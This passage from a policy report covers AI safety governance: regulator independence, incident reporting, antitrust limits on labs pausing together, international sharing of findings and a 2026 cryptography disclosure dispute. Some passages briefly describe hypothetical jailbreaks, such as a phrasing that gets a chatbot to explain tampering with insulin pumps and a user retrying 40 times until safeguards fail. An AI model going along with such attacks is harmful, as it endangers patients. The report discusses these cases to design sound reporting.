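The American task force's assignment is more one-sided, because it must assess AI's risks while preventing overregulation but has no matching duty to prevent too little regulation. Its brief closely resembles what the Atomic Energy Commission attempted after 1954. The NRC's later history is a fair reason to have someone assess the drawbacks of caution, and a temporary group that only makes recommendations can do less damage than a permanent licensing agency. The task force's February report could make up for the missing duty by stating, for each recommendation, what harm could follow if the government does nothing.

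### When safety helps innovation

Many people deny that there is a trade-off between safety and innovation. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market drives away companies and individuals who want reliable products. It gives the example of facial recognition, where NIST has since 2017 tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and races. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products, and developers can use them to prove that their product is better.

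This works because buyers care about accuracy but can't easily measure it themselves. Without trustworthy tests, a careful developer has trouble charging more than a careless one, so it has less reason to be careful. The test gives developers a reason to improve their engineering, which advances both safety and innovation.

A safety failure can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. After the BSE announcement, the European Union banned British beef exports worldwide for more than three years, including beef from herds that had never had the disease. The ministry had tried to protect farmers by reassuring the public, but this cost farmers far more than an early scare would have. AI developers could suffer in the same way if one company's model caused a disaster and governments restricted every developer.

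Strict rules sometimes lead directly to inventions. Before regulators let deep-water drilling resume in the Gulf, companies had to explain how they would contain a blowout. Exxon, Chevron and others formed a joint company to build containment equipment. Carrigan says Noble Energy got the first new deep-water permit, in February 2011, because it could use a well-capping system from another group of companies. The companies could have built this equipment before the spill, but they had little reason to until their permits depended on it.

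However, Brookings offers an argument and some examples, but no figures on how many customers an unsafe model loses. One of its examples counts against the argument. A security firm found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was more likely than comparable American models to produce harmful material and malicious code. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The app was free and worked well, and malicious code might mostly harm people who hadn't downloaded it.

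Customers will pay for safety when they would bear the harm themselves and can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. A hospital will pay extra for a model that makes fewer prescription errors, so a government may need to do little beyond supplying a good test. The hospital has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help strangers design a virus, because the protection goes mostly to other people. A developer that spends six months on that refusal may lose six months of sales to a rival. Ministers who still want the refusal will have to decide how much that protection is worth.

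## Bringing in privacy and competition authorities

Privacy and competition authorities usually don't take orders from ministers, so ministers can't settle a disagreement with one as they could settle a dispute between the interior and business ministries. If a central government body wants developers to hand over users' conversations, or wants rival companies to adopt a safety measure together, the regulator may decide that the plan breaks the law. The body can consult the regulator, give it evidence and ask the legislature to change the law.

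### Who can give a regulator orders

The European Union gives its privacy authorities the strongest protection from outside influence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee the use of personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the authority's members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". In 2010 the EU's highest court ruled against Germany because state governments supervised some of these authorities. The court held that the risk of influence was enough, even without proof that a government had interfered in a case.

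A 2018 directive gives national competition authorities similar protection from instructions about particular cases. At EU level, however, the European Commission itself enforces both competition law and the AI Act. Its competition officials and the AI Office answer to the same group of commissioners, who can settle disagreements between the two.

Britain kept the GDPR's ban on instructing the privacy regulator when it left the EU. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is less protected. Ministers appoint its board and can replace its head, as they did in 2025. They also send it a "strategic steer", which it doesn't have to follow. Ministers can exempt an agreement between companies from the Competition Act 1998 for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020 they used this power to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. A minister could make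 a similar public order to let AI developers cooperate, without asking the CMA to ignore the law.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has lost most of its independence. Since 1914 Congress had allowed presidents to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 without giving any of these reasons, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling also makes it easier to dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies, though the court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence the same day (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping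 Antitrust Authorities*, the FTC is now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the president's AI task force. The White House can therefore settle a conflict between safety and competition in one meeting, which no British prime minister could do. But companies the president favours might get gentler treatment. A promise from Ferguson also would not protect companies from lawsuits by customers or state governments. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The six companies that signed the White House accord face little antitrust risk for agreeing to hire auditors, but the task force may not be able to authorise a joint slowdown.

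### Users' conversations in an incident report

Safety work involves personal data in at least three situations. Incident reports may contain what users typed. Developers have to watch accounts for signs of misuse, and sometimes want to compare those accounts with a rival's. Companies that offer a model's riskier abilities only to trusted customers have to check who those customers are.

Suppose a developer discovers that a certain way of phrasing a question gets its chatbot to explain how to tamper with insulin pumps. The developer finds 2,000 conversations with such an explanation. Most of the users seem to be curious or to have diabetes, but five accounts appear to belong to people planning to hurt someone. The developer wants to report the failure to the research institute. Officials can design a lawful report in five steps.

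| Step | What officials have to settle | Decision in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the recipient will do with the data | Reproduce the failure and check the repair, and nothing else |
| Minimum data | The least that would serve the purpose | Model version, dates, number of conversations, the phrasing, and 20 examples without names, account numbers or network addresses |
| Access | Who may see it | Four named testers, with a log of every viewing; the counterpart body gets a one-page summary with no conversations |
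| Retention | When it must go | The testers delete the 20 examples once they confirm the repair, or after 90 days at the latest |
| Review | Who checks, and when | Someone outside the team reads the log after six months, asks whether the testers needed the examples, and sends the answer to the privacy regulator |

A purpose as broad as "AI safety" would let the institute keep all 2,000 conversations in case they proved useful. The narrower purpose also stops another department from later using them to look for benefit fraud. The developer should send details of the five suspicious accounts directly to the police, since British law lets a company disclose personal data to prevent a crime. If those details went through the institute, users might see its scientists as informers.

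Even with names removed, a user who mentions a rare illness, a hospital and her daughter's school may be easy to identify, so the testers should treat the 20 examples as personal data. They are also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A statute that describes the institute's task would be a much safer legal basis than a general remit to study AI.

The developer can also remove too much from a report. If one user made 40 attempts over a week before the chatbot's safeguards failed, those attempts show how the failure happened, and a report with only the final message would mislead the testers. A good compromise is for the testers to write their own versions of the conversations. If these cause the same failure, the institute can keep them indefinitely and delete the real ones.

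Consulting the privacy regulator can take too long for an incident report that is due within 72 hours. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the privacy risks of a high-risk use of data before it starts. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to advise and can take six more. The counterpart body should therefore agree a standard form with the regulator before any incident happens. The GDPR and its British version already require governments to consult the regulator when they draft a law on the use of personal data.

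### Monitoring and identity checks

Developers also want to share signs of misuse with each other, including signs of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports a suggestion from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that American companies could share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed prompts" to catch Chinese laboratories doing this.

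Hashing turns a text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, so two companies can find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. This protection is imperfect, because anyone who guesses a short or common prompt can hash the guess and look for a match. Comparing hashes also misses prompts that differ by even a single letter. Network addresses can be personal data too, so companies should share them only for accounts already under suspicion, and should delete them if the suspicion proves wrong.

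Identity checks also create a risk that customers' documents will be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a break-in at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them sent as proof of age. An AI company that checks its customers' passports could avoid this by recording the result and date of each check and then deleting the image. It could not re-examine a suspicious document later, but for most customers this seems a small loss.

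### What a rule costs a small firm

Competition authorities worry that safety rules may burden small firms more than large ones, and that cooperation on safety may turn into collusion.

Suppose a government requires developers of medical AI to test every new version and report incidents. The figures here are invented. Each firm needs a test team, equipment and a lawyer, which together cost £1 million a year whatever the firm's size. Handling reports costs another 0.05 per cent of revenue. The last two columns show what happens if the government opens a shared testing facility that cuts the fixed cost to £200,000.

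| Firm's annual revenue | Cost of the rule | Share of revenue | Cost with shared facility | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | £3.5 million | 0.07% | £2.7 million | 0.05% |
| £200 million | £1.1 million | 0.55% | £300,000 | 0.15% |
| £10 million | £1.005 million | 10% | £205,000 | 2% |

The smallest firm pays the least in pounds but over 140 times as much as the largest in proportion to its revenue. If its profit margin is 8 per cent, the rule eliminates its profit. The shared facility narrows this gap considerably, but the smallest firm still pays nearly 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm does.

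The usual alternative is a size threshold. If the rule exempts firms with revenue below £50 million, the smallest firm pays nothing. But a firm that grows from £49 million to £51 million must pay just over £1 million, more than half of its extra revenue. Phasing in the duties over two or three years would soften this jump. A threshold also exempts small firms whose products are dangerous, even though a faulty model from a start-up can harm a patient as much as one from a large firm.

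Officials can avoid this by requiring tests based on how dangerous a product is and deciding who pays for them based on the firm's size. In the example, paying the remaining £200,000 for each of 40 small firms would cost the public £8 million a year. The EU's AI Act applies a modest version of this idea by requiring member states to set up supervised test environments, called regulatory sandboxes, and giving small firms free, priority access to them.

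Small companies can face a burden that official estimates don't include. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a large company with staff in Washington can find out what officials expect, while a small one may have to guess. The Internet Society's *Policy Framework for the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the 21st Century* reports that practitioners in Canada wanted the government to decide carefully what belongs in statutes, regulations, standards and voluntary codes, so that small and medium-sized firms would not face box-ticking rules. Those firms provide 90 per cent of Canadian employment, by its count.

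### When cooperation becomes collusion

AI companies could make their products safer by working together. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power, setting standards and agreeing to pause development when a model proves dangerous. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade".

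In applying this prohibition, American courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

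Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this justification "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside the transaction, but no court has yet tested this argument.

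The table gives a rough ranking of the legal risks, based largely on Felstead's analysis.

| Form of cooperation | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| A developer warns its rivals about a new jailbreak | Low, if they exchange nothing about prices, customers or release plans |
| Companies test each other's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Low |
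| Companies test each other's unreleased models | Higher, because each learns what the other is about to sell |
| Each company hires the same auditor, who can trigger a pause for all of them | High, though easier to defend than a direct pact |
| Companies sign an agreement to pause | Highest; a court might refuse to hear the safety argument |

A pause is unlikely to hold unless companies commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and penalise anyone who breaks it. Felstead points out that all of these features would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement existed. A company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the arrangement.

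A proposal for AI companies to slow down together has already led to a first lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging this, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in California six days later. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they accept that each company may slow down by itself.

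Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's acknowledgment that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public agreement with an essay is weaker evidence than a signed contract, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed to something. Still, company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less about safety cooperation while the case continues.

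European law leaves more room for a safety argument. The EU and Britain both ban agreements that restrict competition, but exempt those that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 2023 the CMA published guidance on how it would apply these conditions to environmental agreements. It offered companies informal advice on their plans and, for agreements to fight climate change, counted benefits to all British consumers, including those who never buy the product. Similar guidance would help with AI safety agreements, since most of the people a safer model protects may not be its customers. But the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition itself reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

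### Guidance or an exemption

American companies currently have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the two agencies began work on new guidelines, and several groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to cover AI safety. The Mercatus Center wanted guidance on safety testing, standards and privacy-enhancing technologies.

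Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department restarted these letters on 8 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). But Just Security noted that the reviews often take months, which is too slow for a warning about a new jailbreak.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced a bipartisan bill in July that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance about listed risks, including foreign theft of models, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or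 release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted for safety and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of its conduct served another purpose.

The main argument for the bill is that guidance from federal agencies can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. There is a precedent in cyber security. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but many companies still hesitated, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. That law made the rules much clearer, according to a Just Security article whose writers had advised the bill's sponsors and so are not neutral. The article also quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, who testified that members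 had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. But companies do seem to cooperate somewhat already. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together against Chinese copying, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Ferguson said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and added that Trump would set the policy. Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and preferred structured talks about safety (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected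 an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that kept rivals out. Another thought competition agencies lacked the expertise to weigh safety against competition.

The bill's two halves deserve different answers. Sharing information about a jailbreak costs customers almost nothing, and the bill says that this part of the exemption does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets. The part on delays is much riskier, and has several gaps:

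- Companies only have to notify the Justice Department. They don't need its approval, and could start the delay the same day.
- The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.
- If the companies prove their purpose, nobody has to ask whether the delay was worth its cost to customers. The attorney general could still stop it by showing that it would probably increase AI risks overall.
- The department must keep the notice secret and may use it only to decide whether to seek a court order. It apparently couldn't pass a warning about a dangerous model to the government's own AI testers for their work.

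Congress could fix most of this by limiting each delay to perhaps 60 days, requiring approval for anything longer, and having every notice sent to the testing centre. A statute that required developers to stop at a specified danger level would be better. As Felstead observes, companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and elected officials would then be responsible for the decision.

Neither change looks likely soon. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senators also sought to pass the exemption through a defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

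*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state could also authorise AI companies to cooperate on safety. Under the Supreme Court's case law, the state would have to set out a clear policy and actively supervise the companies, but few states have the technical staff to supervise them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. Filing a plan with the government is not an agreement with a rival, but if companies could read their rivals' plans for delaying a release, a plaintiff might argue that the registry let them signal to each other. The authority running the registry should probably keep those parts of the plans confidential.

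### Forums of regulators

Sharing hashed prompts raises both privacy and competition questions, and a company that asks two regulators may get incompatible answers. Several countries have set up forums to prevent this. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, formed in July 2020, includes the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom and, since 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority. A chief executive and a small staff organise joint work under a yearly plan.

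The forum has no legal powers, so it can't fine a company or settle a dispute between its members. Confidentiality laws limit what members may tell each other. The forum has published joint research on the harms of algorithms and how to audit them. In April 2024 it began a one-year trial of an AI and Digital Hub, where a firm with a question for more than one regulator could get a single informal answer.

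The CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office have also worked together on a case where privacy and competition conflicted. Google planned to remove from its Chrome browser the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. This would have improved privacy, but might have hurt rival advertising firms, which had fewer other sources of data than Google. The CMA consulted the privacy regulator and in February 2022 accepted legally binding promises from Google not to favour its own advertising business. Google later abandoned the plan, so the compromise was never tested. The CMA used its own powers to make the promises binding, which the forum could not have done.

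A House of Lords committee concluded in 2021 that voluntary cooperation was not enough. It wanted Parliament to require the regulators to consult each other and to give the forum power to resolve conflicts between them, but the government declined. Much of the forum's published record consists of papers and events, which are poor evidence of whether it works. Better measures would be how often two members give the same company contradictory answers and how long a joint answer takes.

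Canada's equivalent, the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum, began in 2023 with the Competition Bureau, the Privacy Commissioner and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The Copyright Board joined later. The forum too relies on voluntary cooperation, and its joint work includes a paper on synthetic media. The Internet Society found in 2025 that Canada still lacked a coherent framework across privacy, AI, competition and online harms. Regulators can coordinate how they apply existing laws, but filling the gaps between those laws requires legislation from Parliament.

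A 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court shows how a stronger duty to consult could work. A national competition authority may consider whether a company has broken the GDPR, but it must first consult the privacy authority. If the privacy authority doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue alone.

A counterpart body could borrow this arrangement. It would send the forum a draft policy and ask for one written opinion within 30 days, including any disagreements between members. If no opinion arrived, ministers could go ahead, but each regulator could still enforce its own law afterwards. The body's staff and the institute's scientists could attend the forum as observers to explain the finding, but should leave when members discuss a case against a particular company.

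## Linking domestic decisions with foreign policy

Many of the frontier models that people use in Britain, Canada and Australia come from American companies. When one of these countries makes a safety rule for its own citizens, it also regulates those companies, which may complain to the US government. The foreign ministry tries to predict such reactions and, where it can, to win other governments' support in advance.

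A government's diplomats know which countries face the same danger and what ministers have already promised them. They also know about duties that a technical team could easily miss. For example, members of the World Trade Organization must notify each other of draft technical product rules that could affect trade, and normally allow 60 days for comments unless the problem is urgent.

The foreign ministry's aims often conflict with those of other departments. It may want to soften a rule that would annoy an ally, or share a finding that the interior ministry wants to keep secret. It may also want the prime minister to sign a declaration at a summit before anyone has drafted the law needed to carry it out.

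Foreign policy can quickly affect domestic safety work. In September 2026, Britain's institute lost 17 days of access to new American models because of a White House request, and any remedy had to come from ministers and diplomats.

### Sharing findings with other governments

The widest arrangement for sharing research is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to its *Mission Statement* (2024), public institutes and government offices from ten founding members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

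After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The word "safety" disappeared, as it had from the names of the British and American institutes. The new name describes the work fairly well, because the members mostly compare ways of testing models and leave policy to their governments. Early in 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, introduced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July.

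The members have also run tests together. In one, they gave two openly downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm, and the reliability of automatic grading varied too. A government that tested a model only in English could therefore overestimate how safe it was for citizens who speak other languages. Few institutes could have run this test alone, because it needed fluent speakers of all ten languages.

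Singapore, Japan and Britain led the testing exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is the only founding member the department does not list as a participant, which is a significant gap because most leading developers are American.

The network suits findings that would do little harm if they leaked. For more sensitive ones, governments use smaller groups. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the same undertakings for both sides:

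- They will regularly exchange information on frontier models' abilities, new risks and evaluation methods.
- They will improve how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.
- They will share lessons on making their own societies more resilient, and develop compatible security standards.
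- They will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is weaker than a promise to carry them out.

The announcement sets no deadlines and doesn't oblige either government to share specific findings. If the British institute discovered a dangerous flaw in a model that Canadian hospitals use, it would have a channel for warning Canada but wouldn't have to use it. It might also have promised the developer confidentiality. Before testing begins, institutes should ask developers for permission to pass serious findings to named allies.

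By custom, an intelligence agency that receives a secret normally can't pass it on without permission from the agency that supplied it. This makes governments more willing to share, but it could prevent Canadian officials from showing a British warning to the hospitals. Britain could avoid this by sending two versions, one secret and one that Canada may give to anyone who needs it.

Suppose the institute finds that a model can disable the safety controls at water treatment plants. Different recipients need different parts of the result.

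| Recipient | What to send | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Which kind of controller is at risk and how to protect it | The steps of the attack |
| Other institutes in the network | The design of the test and how to score it | The prompts that worked and the developer's trade secrets |
| A close ally with the same controllers | The full result and the logs, over a secure link | Only what a developer or another ally has forbidden Britain to pass on |
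| A rival government | If an attack has started, its symptoms and how to stop it | Everything about the test |

The foreign ministry should help write such a table before a crisis, because an ally that learns of a danger from the news may be slower to share its own findings.

### The cryptography dispute

A much harder decision about disclosure became public in December 2026. It concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets.

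VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the American testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the NSA and two other American cyber security bodies revealed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, they judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI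 Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate, but readers had to infer this. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

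On 8 December the NSA disputed part of these reports, denying that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause or for narrower research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), so the request is well reported but unconfirmed.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause and warned against slowing legitimate research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

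*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported caution in disclosing discoveries, because defenders may need time to prepare, but opposed slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argued that people trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, a commercial interest that the article discloses.

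History mostly supports her. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method that the agency kept secret. Three academics in the United States published essentially the same method, now called RSA, in 1977. IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers in 1974 and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics published it about 16 years later. Secrecy delayed the publication of both methods but didn't prevent it, and AI will probably make such delays shorter. But even a four-year delay is useful if people use it to replace the weak systems.

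### Questions to answer before restricting a finding

An official who receives a request for secrecy should be able to answer the questions in this table. The second column applies them to the cryptography dispute.

| Question | Answer as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What would the restriction cover? | The companies withheld their methods; the reported request covered the research itself |
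| Can people protect themselves without the details? | Largely, by moving to newer encryption |
| How soon could someone else make the discovery? | Possibly soon, since two companies found weaknesses separately |
| Who needs to know privately? | The companies mentioned telling only the US government |
| Who wants the secrecy, and with what power? | The NSA, reportedly, through a request and not a public order |
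| When does it end, and who reviews it? | Nobody has announced a date or a reviewer |

The best argument for withholding the methods is that attackers would find them very useful, while defenders don't need them. NIST has published "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, and the companies found that the new weaknesses don't affect those standards. A bank can switch to them without knowing how an attack on the old ones works.

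However, switching takes years. A June 2026 executive order gave American agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A message they copy this year will be readable once an attack exists, however fast its owner upgrades. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Governments that ask for secrecy should press other organisations to do the same.

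A pause in the research is much harder to justify. It would stop American companies from learning which systems fail next, while anyone outside the agreement could continue the research. Fear of theft is a better argument for stronger security and a small team, which the NSA also reportedly requested, than for a pause.

Anthropic's earlier decisions suggest a workable rule of withholding findings only when they affect cryptography in current use. In July it published attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system in use. In November Anthropic showed results on one family of post-quantum methods to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. It withheld only the December findings, which affect cryptography that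 people rely on now.

The foreign ministry should object on the fourth question. British and Canadian banks use much the same encryption as American ones. If the US government withheld the details, its allies would have to redesign their systems based only on a vague public notice. Telling allies increases the risk of a leak, but it would let a few named cryptographers in each country judge how urgent the work was.

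The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a weakness that endangers banks may help its spies. The United States already has a procedure for a similar conflict over ordinary software flaws. Under a charter published in 2017, officials from several agencies, including the State and Commerce Departments, decide whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. They have to consider the effect on relations with other countries. A counterpart body could chair a similar committee for AI findings. Each restriction would expire after 90 days unless the committee gave written reasons for renewing it.

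VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thought the handling of the encryption findings seemed smart. It may well have been, but outsiders can't judge decisions they don't know about. The same small committee of legislators with security clearance could at least review these decisions.

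### What the Paris Call commits governments to

Diplomats also try to turn a national position into an international one. On 9 November 2026 France gathered signatures for a political declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. A later list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and has nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

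The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The aims are sensible, and the shutdown promise is unusually specific.

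Other promises are easy to avoid. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and apparently decide for themselves when that is. The signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for serious incidents, but left the details open. They recognised the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call has no deadlines, no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and no one to check compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak.

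The signatories also did not specify who decides what counts as sensitive. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptography findings, which they could do without breaking the promise.

The Call also shows that governments can make commitments abroad that they lack the domestic law to fulfil. The signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. But Britain has no authority with the power to enforce such standards on frontier developers, and Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Britain's Parliament normally has 21 sitting days to object to a treaty before ministers ratify it. This procedure doesn't cover political declarations, so a prime minister doesn't have to ask Parliament before promising something that only Parliament can deliver.

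A counterpart body can reduce this risk by reviewing the draft before the minister travels. Its staff should write beside each promise the law or budget that supports it, the official responsible and a date. If any of these is missing, the minister can still sign, but should tell Parliament what the government needs to do next.

### What the United States and China wrote down

The United States and China, the two countries missing from the Paris Call, had made a narrower agreement during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same text the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI", according to the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The similar wording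 is good evidence that the two governments agreed to the same thing.

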